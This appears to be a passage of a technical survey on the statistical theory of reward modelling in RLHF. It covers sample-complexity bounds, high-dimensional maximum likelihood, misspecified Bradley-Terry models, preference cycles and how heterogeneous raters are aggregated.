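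### Dependence on the range of scores

Whether the exponential factor is a weakness of the proofs or a real difficulty depends on which responses raters compare. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the factor to the step from preference probabilities, which are estimated from raters' choices, to score gaps. Dividing an error in a probability by the slope of the logistic function gives the resulting error in the score gap. When the gap is 0, the slope is 0.25, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability becomes an error of 0.004 in the gap. When the gap is 5, the slope is much smaller, and the same error in the probability becomes an error of 0.15 in the gap.

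In some datasets this problem is unavoidable. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one bad response and two good ones. Suppose their true scores are 0, 8 and 10. Raters always compare a new response with one from a fixed reference policy, which almost always gives the bad response. The bad response beats the response scoring 8 about once in 3,000 comparisons and the one scoring 10 about once in 22,000. Until the bad response wins a comparison, the data look the same for both good responses.

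Li and Yan prove that an algorithm that collects comparisons this way has at least a 1/64 chance of still choosing a suboptimal policy after e^10/2 (about 11,000) comparisons. If raters compared the two good responses directly, they would prefer the better one 88% of the time, and a majority vote of nine raters would identify it 99.8% of the time.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, called SE-POPO, takes advantage of this. It works in online learning, where the developer collects new comparisons during training. In each round, raters compare the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent. At the end of the round, the improved policy becomes the next opponent, so the gaps stay small enough for comparisons to be informative. The number of rounds is about R_max, the width of the range of true scores. Earlier researchers had conjectured that an exponential dependence on this range might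 be unavoidable in online learning. Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best with a number of samples proportional to

d × R_max^7 / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The d here counts features of pairs of responses, because their main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in such features.

SE-POPO's seventh-power dependence on R_max is not always better than an exponential one. Because errors shrink as 1/√n, an error factor of e^(R_max) multiplies the required sample size by e^(2R_max). At R_max = 5, that factor is about 22,000, while 5^7 is about 78,000. At R_max = 10, the exponential factor is about 485 million, while the seventh power is 10 million. If the other constants are equal, SE-POPO's guarantee is better only when R_max is above about 6.6 or below about 1.6.

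The experiments show modest gains. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with an existing reward model in place of human raters. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for a standard method with no deliberate exploration and 73.0% for an exploration method whose guarantee contains an exponential factor. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a different judge, SE-POPO scored 40.1, the standard method 36.1 and the other exploration method 38.2. If the exponential factor had described the older methods' performance in practice, they would probably have done much worse.

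Comparing only the current policy's own responses doesn't always help. In Li and Yan's second example, an optimistic algorithm that does this may fail to try the best response for exponentially many rounds. Their own method compares responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one, and its cumulative loss grows only polynomially with every parameter of the problem. They prove this bound for a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and they conjecture that avoiding exponential dependence always worsens the rate.

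Exponential factors also persist in recent work. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that cumulative loss in online learning grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound includes a factor of e^(2η), where η is one divided by the weight of the penalty for leaving the initial policy. Li and Yan cite penalty weights of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT. With scores scaled between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.02, the factor is about 10^43.

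A developer with a fixed dataset can't choose new comparisons but can check how lopsided the existing ones are. If most pairs match a strong response with a weak one, the data contain little information about which of several strong responses is best, and no estimator can recover what is missing. The worst-case γ greatly overstates the difficulty when many pairs are close and cover the relevant features.

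### Guarantees that depend on the problem

An instance-dependent guarantee depends on how hard the actual problem is, rather than on the hardest problem in the class. The difference can be very large. Suppose n raters compare the same two responses and the developer keeps the one that wins the majority vote. The loss is the score gap between the responses if the vote picks the worse one, and zero otherwise. The table gives the expected loss for several true gaps, and for the gap that makes the expected loss largest at each n.

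| Raters | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 | Worst gap for this n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.0049 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.0000004 | 0.031 | 0.0048 | 0.034 |
| 1,001 | below 10^(−50) | 0.0057 | 0.0044 | 0.011 |

The last column falls as 1/√n, the minimax rate. No single problem follows that column, because the gap that gives the largest loss shrinks as raters are added, from about 0.45 with 11 raters to 0.05 with 1,001. For any fixed gap, the loss eventually falls exponentially. The exponential fall is obvious by 101 raters when the gap is 1, but has hardly begun at 1,001 when the gap is 0.01.

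Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a result of this kind for the same linear setting as Zhu and colleagues, with a finite list of prompts and responses. Their algorithm estimates the gap between any two responses by combining the observed log odds from other pairs, with weights chosen to keep the variance low. Its expected loss is at most

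exp(−n / (C × H)),

where H measures the hardness of the problem. For each inferior response to each prompt, they divide a measure of the variance of its estimated gap from the best response by the square of the true gap. H is the largest of these ratios. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve the dependence on H in general.

This rate is hard to use, although it looks far better than 1/√n. It holds only "for all sufficiently large n", and how large depends on the problem. H depends on the true gaps, which are what the developer wants to learn. The constant C depends on R, the largest absolute score, and one step in the proof of the lower bound determines the information in the data only to within a factor of e^(6R), which is about 400 when R is 1. A factor of 400 inside the exponent means 400 times as many comparisons.

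H also tends to be large for language models, because the hardest pair determines it and one of the many possible responses to a prompt is usually almost as good as the best. If only direct comparisons provide information about that pair, n/H is the number of times raters compared it, multiplied by the squared gap. For a gap of 0.1 and a single comparison, n/H is 0.01, and the bound is close to 1. Choosing a response that is 0.1 worse would hardly matter to a user, but the exponential rate starts only when the method can reliably avoid such mistakes. Chen and Tan also prove a bound for the same algorithm that holds at every n and falls as 1/√n.

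The proportion of pairs that the reward model orders correctly may be a better basis for a practical guarantee. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a finite-sample bound on this proportion. The model orders a pair correctly if its error in the gap is smaller than the true gap. So, for any threshold k, the proportion of correctly ordered pairs is at least the proportion with a true gap of k or more, minus the mean squared error divided by k². For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and 80% of pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5, then at least 76% are in the right order. A single near-tie hardly affects this figure, but it could determine H.

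When developers can keep collecting data, they don't need to know beforehand how hard the problem is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) describes an algorithm that keeps comparing actions until its confidence intervals identify a best one, so it stops sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. The number of comparisons still grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap in preference probability. The algorithm also relies on raters judging batches of outcomes instead of single responses.

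### What lower bounds establish

A minimax lower bound shows that every method has at least a certain error on some problem in the class. It can't show that a particular problem is hard, because a method that ignores the data and always gives the answer that happens to be right for that problem would have no error on it. This is why Chen and Tan state even their instance-dependent lower bound for a pair of problems, where a method that does very well on one has to do badly on the other.

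As with efficiency, the order of the quantifiers matters. Every method has a problem on which it does badly, but that problem can differ between methods. The proof in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) first fixes a learner, then finds a reward function on which that learner has a large loss with probability at least 1/8. A developer who knows something about the true reward function may be able to rule out the bad problems for one method but not for another.

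Lower bounds also change with the class and the goal. The class in *Pointwise or Pairwise* includes true reward functions that the model can only approximate, which adds a second term to the lower bound that more data don't reduce. Changing the goal can make learning faster. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty for moving away from the initial policy in the goal. The best policy can then change the probability of a response by at most a factor of e^η in either direction, so the initial policy already covers everything the best policy would do.

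Wu and colleagues show that, with the penalty, a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε is enough to get within ε of the best policy, even without pessimism. The usual lower bound for learning without the penalty is proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 comparisons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The constants may cancel the advantage, since Wu and colleagues' bound for online learning includes a factor of e^η. The 1/ε² bound is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the goal developers train for, which includes the penalty.

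Lower bounds are most useful for deciding where to look for improvements. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, a new estimator can improve the worst case by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on n, d or Λ. Better coverage can do more. The bounds are proportional to Λ/√n, so halving Λ lowers them as much as collecting four times as many comparisons. The other way to improve is to use knowledge that the problem class leaves out.

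In the hard problems used in the proof, each prompt has its own separate features, so with d = 4,096 there are about 1,365 prompts, and comparisons on one provide no information about the others. Reward models, however, work by applying what they learn from one prompt to similar ones. If a few directions in the hidden state account for most of the differences between responses, the effective dimension is much smaller than 4,096, and a minimax rate that counts every direction equally describes a harder problem than the developer's.

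## When parameters are many and comparisons few

Classical efficiency theory keeps the number of parameters d fixed while the number of comparisons n grows, so every parameter eventually has plenty of data. Reward models don't reach that state. If only the 4,096 weights of a last layer on Llama 3.1 8B are trained, HelpSteer3 provides about ten comparisons per weight, and a dataset of 20,000 comparisons provides about five. The 400,000 comparisons used for an 8-billion-parameter reward model in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) would provide about a hundred. Training the whole network adds billions of weights without adding data, which leaves far less than one comparison per weight.

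A more realistic theory lets n and d grow together while d/n stays fixed. Statisticians call this proportional asymptotics, and it leads to quite different results.

### Maximum likelihood at a fixed ratio

When the score is linear in the hidden state, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' hidden states. Textbooks often treat five or ten observations per feature as enough for the classical formulas.

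Sur and Candès (2018) tested this rule in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* with 4,000 observations and 800 features, or 0.2 features per observation. The features were independent and normal, and the labels followed the logistic model exactly. If the observations were preference comparisons, the true score gaps would have a standard deviation of 2.24, so raters would choose the higher-scoring response 79% of the time.

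The classical theory failed in three ways. The MLE overstated the true weights by a factor of about 1.5. For weights whose true value was zero, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the inverse Fisher information predicts 2.66. The usual likelihood-ratio test, set to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, rejected it 10.8% of the time. When set to 0.01%, it rejected a true hypothesis nearly 14 times as often as it should have.

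Sur and Candès also derived formulas that predict these errors. Each estimated weight is approximately the true weight times a constant α, plus normal noise. Both α and the size of the noise depend only on d/n and the standard deviation of the true gaps. The formulas are accurate well before the limit. When d/n is 0.1, they predict an α of 1.168, and simulations with 2,000 observations gave 1.170.

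We can use the formulas to calculate how the fitted model would perform on new pairs with the same strength of signal.

| | 10 comparisons per feature | 5 comparisons per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Factor multiplying the true gap | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in a gap | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| The same, according to classical theory | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Root-mean-square error in a gap | 1.12 | 2.40 |
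| New pairs in the right order | 88% | 82% |
| Average loss per new comparison | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| How often raters choose a response that the model gives a 90% chance | 81% | 69% |

A model that gave every response the same score would have a root-mean-square error of 2.24 and a loss of 0.69. At five comparisons per feature, the MLE therefore estimates score gaps less accurately than that model does, and its loss is barely lower. It still puts 82% of new pairs in the right order.

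The first column corresponds to HelpSteer3 with Llama's last layer, and the second to 20,000 comparisons. Weaker preferences would reduce both the stretch and the extra noise.

Real hidden-state features are correlated, so the data vary mainly in a few directions. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, prove that α and the noise in the gaps are the same for any correlations between normal features. This is because a linear transformation makes the features independent, and the MLE transforms with them. With 4,096 normal features, the gaps are therefore as noisy as if the features were independent, even if nearly all the variation lies in fifty directions.

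The proofs assume normally distributed features. Sur and Candès got the same results with simulated genetic features that take only the values 0, 1 and 2, and they expect the theory to hold whenever extreme values are rare. A developer would need to check whether extreme values are rare in hidden states.

### Separable data

With few enough comparisons, some weight vector gives the chosen response the higher score in every training pair. Statisticians call such data separable. Scaling up that vector always raises the likelihood, so no finite MLE exists, just as when every rater prefers A to B. This can happen even when raters are inconsistent, because with enough features a linear score can fit labels assigned by coin flip.

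Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the ratio at which this happens for normal features. In large samples, the MLE almost always exists if d/n is below

minimum over t of the average of max(0, Z − tV)²,

and almost never exists above it. Z is a standard normal variable. V is the true score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

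If the labels are coin flips, the threshold is 1/2. It falls as preferences become stronger, because clear preferences are easier to fit perfectly, and is about 0.33 for the signal in the table. With 4,096 features, the MLE does not exist with fewer than 8,192 comparisons if the labels are coin flips, or fewer than about 12,600 if the signal is as strong as in the table. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to other choice models.

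The change is abrupt even in finite samples. In simulations with 4,000 observations and labels set by fair coin flips, Candès and Sur found that the MLE existed in every run where the ratio of parameters to observations was below 0.5. Developers can use a linear program to check whether a given dataset is separable instead of relying on the formula.

Sur and Candès use the threshold to measure the strength of the signal. The analyst takes smaller and smaller random subsets of the data until they become separable, then finds the signal strength that would put the threshold there. If subsets of a dataset with 4,096 features became separable at about 12,600 comparisons, the standard deviation of the true gaps would be about 2.24. The formulas then give the stretch, which the analyst can divide out. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that this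 correction is unavailable once the full dataset is separable.

HelpSteer3 has about three times as many comparisons as the threshold for training the last layer alone. But when a developer trains all 8 billion weights, the network can almost certainly fit every label, in which case the MLE in the efficiency theorems doesn't exist.

A low ratio of parameters to comparisons doesn't guarantee a finite estimate either. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The MLE puts an infinite gap between the first and third, whichever wins. The third wins with probability 0.27, and a policy trained on the estimated scores would then choose it, even though its true score is 0. Only one of the 1,001 comparisons involves the third response,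 so one of the two unknown gaps has almost no data.

### Which errors matter for a reward model

Multiplying every score by 1.5 doesn't change their order. If the developer uses the reward model just to pick the best of several responses, only the order matters, as Sun and colleagues argue. The added noise does change the order. At five comparisons per feature, the MLE gets 18% of pairs wrong, all because of this noise.

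The stretch matters when anyone uses the model's probabilities, for example to decide which labels look like mistakes. It is easy to correct by multiplying every score by a single number, and a developer can estimate the best multiplier from a few thousand held-out comparisons. In the five-per-feature example, multiplying by 0.38 would lower the average loss from 0.68 to 0.52 without changing the order of any pair. This shrinks the scores more than dividing by 1.5 would, because it also allows for the noise.

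The stretch also weakens the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In the formula that Zhu and colleagues use, the best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

initial probability × exp(score / penalty weight).

Suppose the initial policy gives two responses equally often, their scores differ by 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5. The trained policy then gives the better response 88% of the time. If the reward model inflates the gap to 1.5, this rises to 95%, the same as if the developer had cut the penalty weight to 0.33. Developers usually set the weight by trial and error, which compensates if the reward model inflates every gap by the same factor. But a weight chosen for one reward model may be too low for another trained on fewer comparisons.

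### Why reward models train at all

Reward models work even though the MLE does so badly, partly because developers start from pretrained features and usually stop after a single pass over the data, well short of the MLE. Zhu and colleagues note that the InstructGPT team saw the loss on held-out comparisons get worse after the first pass.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear scores with more features than comparisons. The features are normally distributed, and the labels follow the logistic model. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and lengthens the weight vector as it fits the data. The paper proves that with a well-chosen stopping time, the expected loss on new pairs approaches the best possible value as the number of comparisons grows. If training continues indefinitely,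 that loss goes to infinity.

Stopping early also improves the order of the scores. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any method that fits every training label has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound from its value at 40,500 comparisons would take about 3 × 10^18 comparisons. Early stopping can reach a small error with a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks.

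Their bound also shows how a few important directions can help. For early-stopped training, the excess loss is at most a constant times

(length of the true weight vector) × (k/n + √(T/n)),

plus a smaller term. Here k can be any whole number, and T is the total variance of the features outside their k most variable directions. The best k acts as an effective dimension. If the variance of the i-th direction falls as 1/i² and n is 40,500, the best k is about 22, and the expression in the second bracket is about 0.0016. With equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the corresponding figure is d/n, or 0.10.

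This is consistent with Zhao, Sur and Candès, because correlated features don't help the MLE, which fits every direction fully. Gradient descent fits high-variance directions first, so stopping early leaves the weights on the others near zero. An explicit penalty on the squared length of the weight vector (L2 regularisation) has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues prove that when the stopping time and penalty strength are matched, the two methods give weight vectors at most 45 degrees apart, with lengths within a factor of 3.5.

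The benefit depends on whether raters care about the high-variance directions. Under the 1/i² pattern, the thousandth direction has a standard deviation of 0.001. To account for a typical score difference of 1, it would need a weight of 1,000, and a weight vector that long would make the bound useless. Pretraining plausibly helps, because a language model's hidden state already represents much of what a text says and how well it says it.

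Some methods assume that preferences lie along only a few directions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits preferences into components of the final linear layer, and *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) builds low-dimensional structure into its model. A developer can test the assumption by keeping only the top 50 or 500 directions, refitting the last layer and measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons.

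The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which a developer doesn't know, so they have to choose one using held-out data. The theorem also assumes fixed features. Training the whole network changes the features, so the theorem then applies at best by analogy.

### Bounds for deep networks

Other theorems do cover neural networks. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of a network fitted by maximum likelihood when the true reward is a smooth function of d inputs. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bound on the squared error is proportional to

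d^(β+1) × n^(−β/(d + 2β)),

where β is a whole number that measures smoothness, roughly how many derivatives of the reward function stay bounded.

For d = 4,096 and β = 1, the exponent on n is −1/4,098. Halving the bound would take 2^4,098 times as many comparisons, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The exponent improves if we assume a much smoother reward, but then d^(β+1) becomes enormous. The rate that Sun and colleagues prove for networks has the same problem, because d again appears in the denominator of the exponent.

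Luo and colleagues also prescribe the size of the network. For 4,096 inputs, β = 1 and 40,500 comparisons, their formulas give about 185,000 layers, each nearly 8 billion units wide. Their other assumptions include a finite list of possible responses and enough comparisons to link them all. Language models can give far too many responses to link this way.

One of their results, which depends less on the network, is that a given error in the scores harms the policy less when the best response usually wins clearly. Their margin condition limits how often the best response's chance of beating another is close to 1/2. Without it, the loss from choosing the top-scoring response is at most proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the scores. With the clearest preferences, it is at most proportional to the squared error, so a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.001 instead of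 0.1, ignoring constants.

Luo and colleagues describe this condition as verifiable because an analyst can estimate the winning probabilities. This is difficult when most pairs have only one label. The estimates would have to come from the fitted model, which exaggerates the probabilities in this regime and would make preferences look clearer than they are. Asking many raters about a sample of pairs would be a better test, but the condition still covers every alternative to the best response, including the near-ties that made H large in the previous section.

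The experiments involve a much easier problem than reward modelling. They used ten inputs, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons, or about 1,600 per input. Networks across a wide range of sizes did nearly equally well, and the largest did worse. The loss rose when more of the labels were made ambiguous.

### A bound that doesn't mention dimension

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best policy, counting both reward and the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The bound, which they call dimension-free, shrinks as 1/√n.

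The theorem, however, assumes that the true rewards are available during training, so n is the number of prompts, and there are no comparisons or label noise. If the prompts cover every feature direction, the policy that does best on them recovers the true reward weights exactly. The theorem therefore addresses whether a policy trained on some prompts will do well on others, and leaves out error in the reward model.

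When coverage is incomplete, Li and colleagues rely on a feature coverage condition. Every response's feature vector must lie almost entirely within the directions that vary in the training data, and the part outside those directions must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. A developer can measure that part on held-out prompts, but the condition applies to every possible prompt and response, so no sample can confirm it.

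The dimension also returns through the constant. The bound grows as the smallest positive variance among the covered directions falls. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the variances add up to at most 1, so with k covered directions the smallest is at most 1/k. Putting this into their formula, with the limit on the weight vector's length also set to 1, makes the main term at least

5.7 × √(k/n).

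For k = 4,096 and n = 40,500, this is 1.8, and a logarithmic factor raises the bound to about 70 at 95% confidence. The shortfall can't exceed 6 under the same assumptions, so the bound doesn't narrow the range of possible shortfalls. Unequal variances weaken the bound further.

Li and colleagues' simulations show the predicted 1/√n decline, but they use only 24 and 32 dimensions. At those sizes k is small, and the constant can stay moderate. To apply the formula to a real reward model, a developer could compute the variances of its hidden-state features under the current policy. With a dataset the size of HelpSteer3, a few thousand covered directions would be enough to make the guarantee uninformative.

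## What a reward model converges to when the choice model is wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities for some set of true scores. If they don't, the MLE usually still converges as comparisons accumulate. Its limit depends partly on which responses the raters compared, and can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one the developer wanted.

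### The pseudo-true reward

A model is misspecified if no value of its parameters describes how the data arise. Building on work by Berk and by Huber, White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, found that the MLE of such a model still converges to a well-defined limit under general conditions. That limit may not be the quantity the analyst cares about. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, describes it as the "best approximation to the truth possible within the assumed model".

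"Best" here means maximising the expected log likelihood under the real data distribution. As the dataset grows, the average log likelihood at each parameter value approaches this expectation, and the MLE converges to the parameter value that maximises it, if there is only one. For a reward model, the resulting score function is called the pseudo-true reward.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* works out what this means for Bradley-Terry training. Suppose a rater prefers the first response in a pair with probability p, and the reward model predicts q. The expected loss is a constant plus the average, over the compared pairs, of

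p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probabilities. It is the extra loss per comparison from predicting q when the true probability is p, and it is zero only when p and q are equal.

The average weights each pair by how often raters compare it. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones under this weighting. Mathematicians call this a projection.

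A simulation in the same paper separates the two kinds of error. In one version, simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the other, no scores could reproduce their preference probabilities, but the pseudo-true reward was the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 in the first version and from 0.25 to 0.07 in the second. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first version, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points in the second, because even the pseudo-true reward predicted those raters' choices badly.

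### When raters can follow the model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the odds that A beats B are 2 to 1 and the odds that B beats C are 3 to 1, the odds that A beats C must be 6 to 1. Because odds multiply in this way, their product around any closed loop of comparisons is 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves an equivalent condition: a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if and only if there is a positive function h of a single response such that the odds that A beats B equal h(A)/h(B) for every compared pair.

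The condition applies only to pairs that raters compare. A dataset with two responses per prompt has no loops, so if every response had its own free score, the formula could fit any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Such a dataset gives no direct evidence against the choice model. The error would appear later, when the policy writes a third response to the prompt and the reward model ranks it against the other two.

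Some ways of building a dataset guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose a developer draws the chosen response from a strong language model and the rejected one, independently, from a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model is then exactly right, and a response's score is the log of its probability under the strong model divided by its probability under the weak one. A response that the strong model is three times as likely to write as the weak one has a score of log 3, or about 1.1. Because this score measures how typical a response is of the strong model compared with the weak one, a reward model can learn to favor habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with quality, even when the choice model is correct.

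If a developer makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are far from independent. The paper treats this as a sign that the choice model may be misspecified. It isn't proof, because independent draws could also produce the same preference probabilities.

### Dependence on which pairs raters compare

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. The odds in each pair are 1.5, and they multiply to 3.4 around the loop, so no scores fit all three pairs. The pseudo-true reward then depends on which pairs the raters see.

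| Pairs compared | Ranking | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 69% of the time | 40% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A 69% of the time | 40% |
| All three equally | Tie | 50% in every pair | 60% or 40% |

In the first row, the score gap between A and B is log 1.5, or 0.41, and so is the gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is therefore 0.81, which gives the prediction of 69%. The model fits the pairs that raters compared perfectly but is wrong about A and C, which they never compared. A ranks first in the first row and last in the second, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both.

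A group of raters can produce a cycle even when each rater's ranking is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three raters, whose rankings, in the letters used here, are C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each rater picked at random 40% of the time, these two-thirds majorities would become the 60% preferences in the table.

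Leaving out a pair is an extreme case, but a similar problem arises when a policy writes both responses in each comparison. Munos and colleagues prove that if no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the pseudo-true reward changes with the policy, even between policies that could write all the same responses. For the cycle, the effect is as follows:

- If the policy writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A ranks first, and the model predicts that A beats C 64% of the time.
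- If it writes C 80% of the time, B ranks first and A last.
- If it writes A 80% of the time, C ranks first.

The top-ranked response is always the one that beats the policy's most common response, so training in rounds could make the policy cycle through A, B and C. If the policy mostly writes B, the comparisons favor A. Training then moves the policy towards A, the next comparisons favor C, and those after that favor B again. Deliberately selecting pairs changes both what the reward model converges to and the amount of noise.

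Munos and colleagues prove that even when the choice model is wrong, the pseudo-true reward correctly predicts how often each response beats a random response from the policy that generated the data, provided every response has its own score. Responses with higher scores therefore have higher average win rates. In the cycle with equal sampling, every response wins half its comparisons, so the tied scores match the average win rates but do not show any of the three preferences.

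One proposal is to replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. A preference model can represent a cycle, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions don't depend on which policy wrote the training responses. The developer then trains the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, where no other policy's responses beat its own more than half the time. If the three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, the equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time. With finite data, the preference model's accuracy still depends on which responses the developer sampled.

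Even when the Bradley-Terry model is right, small errors in the learned probabilities can greatly change the prediction for a pair that was never compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time, which implies that A beats C 67% of the time. With the second pair still at 2%, a reward model that learned 98.01% for the first would predict 50% for A against C, and one that learned 99.99% would predict 99.5%. (The paper prints 96% for the last figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.) When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the probabilities for the compared pairs may not determine the missing one at all.

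### Raters who feel more or less strongly

The Bradley-Terry model can fail to recover what a developer wants even with two responses and no cycle. Suppose each rater follows the model but has their own scores for the responses. For 70% of raters, response 1 scores 2 units higher, and for the other 30%, response 0 scores 20 units higher. This is a variant of an example in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025).

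The first group chooses option 1 88% of the time, and the second group almost never does. Overall, raters choose option 1 in 0.7 × 0.88, or 62%, of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices converges to a difference of log(0.62/0.38), or about +0.47, in favor of option 1. The average difference in the raters' own scores is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.6,

which favors option 0 by a wide margin.

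More comparisons make this worse. With 10 comparisons, the fitted difference has the same sign as the average 14% of the time, and the vote is tied another 19% of the time. With 100 comparisons, it has the same sign less than 1% of the time. The estimator converges to +0.47, so with more data, sampling noise is less likely to produce the opposite sign. In general, how quickly this happens depends on the size of the bias relative to the noise.

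In the original example, the majority prefers option 1 by just 1 unit. The fitted difference stays positive no matter how strongly the other 30% object to option 1, so the loss to the population as a whole has no limit.

Changing the estimator would not solve this problem, because if each rater answers once, a population in which everyone favors option 1 by 0.47 produces exactly the same data. Asking the same people repeatedly would reveal the two groups, but distinguishing a preference of 10 units from one of 20 would take tens of thousands of answers per question, since a rater with a 10-unit preference picks the less preferred option only about once in 22,000 answers.

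Whether +0.47 is a mistake depends on the developer's aim. It has the right sign if the developer wants the option that most raters prefer. The average of −4.6 is the right target only if the developer wants to add up strengths of preference across people. That is a moral choice, and it assumes that one rater's unit counts the same as another's. Aouad and colleagues adopt this goal, citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but note that recovering the average is impossible in general.

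With three or more responses, the fitted scores may not follow the majority either. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B's average win rate is 67.5% (45% against A and 90% against C), while A's is 55%. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the result from Munos and colleagues implies that the pseudo-true reward ranks B first. Ranking by average win rate is called the Borda count, and here it favors B because B wins easily against a weak response.

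### What the sign estimator changes

In the linear setting, where each rater has a personal vector of weights on the features, Aouad and colleagues derive how standard training combines the raters. If the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed, the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average of

p(1 − p) × (rater's weight vector),

where p(1 − p) is the variance of that rater's choices, averaged over pairs. Raters with strong preferences choose predictably, so the variance of their choices is small and their weight vectors count for less.

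Under the formula, a rater's influence levels off as the rater's preferences grow stronger. Their paper describes a stronger effect, in which raters with extreme preferences are ignored in the limit. Influence levels off because it is the product of the weight vector and the variance, and the variance shrinks roughly in proportion as the weight vector grows. For example, a rater whose score gaps have a standard deviation of 10 has only 1.9 times as much influence as one whose gaps have a standard deviation of 1. Making the first rater's preferences stronger still would add almost nothing. Standard training therefore gives raters with firm views nearly equal influence.

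The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of the comparisons in which the scores disagree with the rater's choice. It assumes that for every rater who departs from the average in one direction, another departs equally in the opposite direction. Under this symmetry, a majority prefers whichever response has the higher average score. Minimising the number of disagreements then recovers the order of the average scores, while standard training can remain biased.

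The assumption fails in the example with 70% and 30%, because the two groups differ in size and in distance from the average. The sign estimator would also choose option 1, so it doesn't correct the error in the example that motivates it. It has an advantage when disagreement is roughly symmetric and the strength of raters' preferences differs across many pairs that share features.

This protection requires more data. With n comparisons, the proved bound on the sign estimator's error shrinks as n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four. The count of disagreements is also hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so in practice Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation and gradually sharpen it during training.

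A test of the method used 200 simulated people. For each one, GPT-4o-mini was given a summary of a real person's survey answers, and its preference probabilities were recorded on 43,834 pairs of responses. The true weights came from fitting these probabilities with 2,880 features from another language model. With 200,000 sampled comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator. Standard training put about 12% of pairs in the wrong order, and the sign estimator about 8%. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it.

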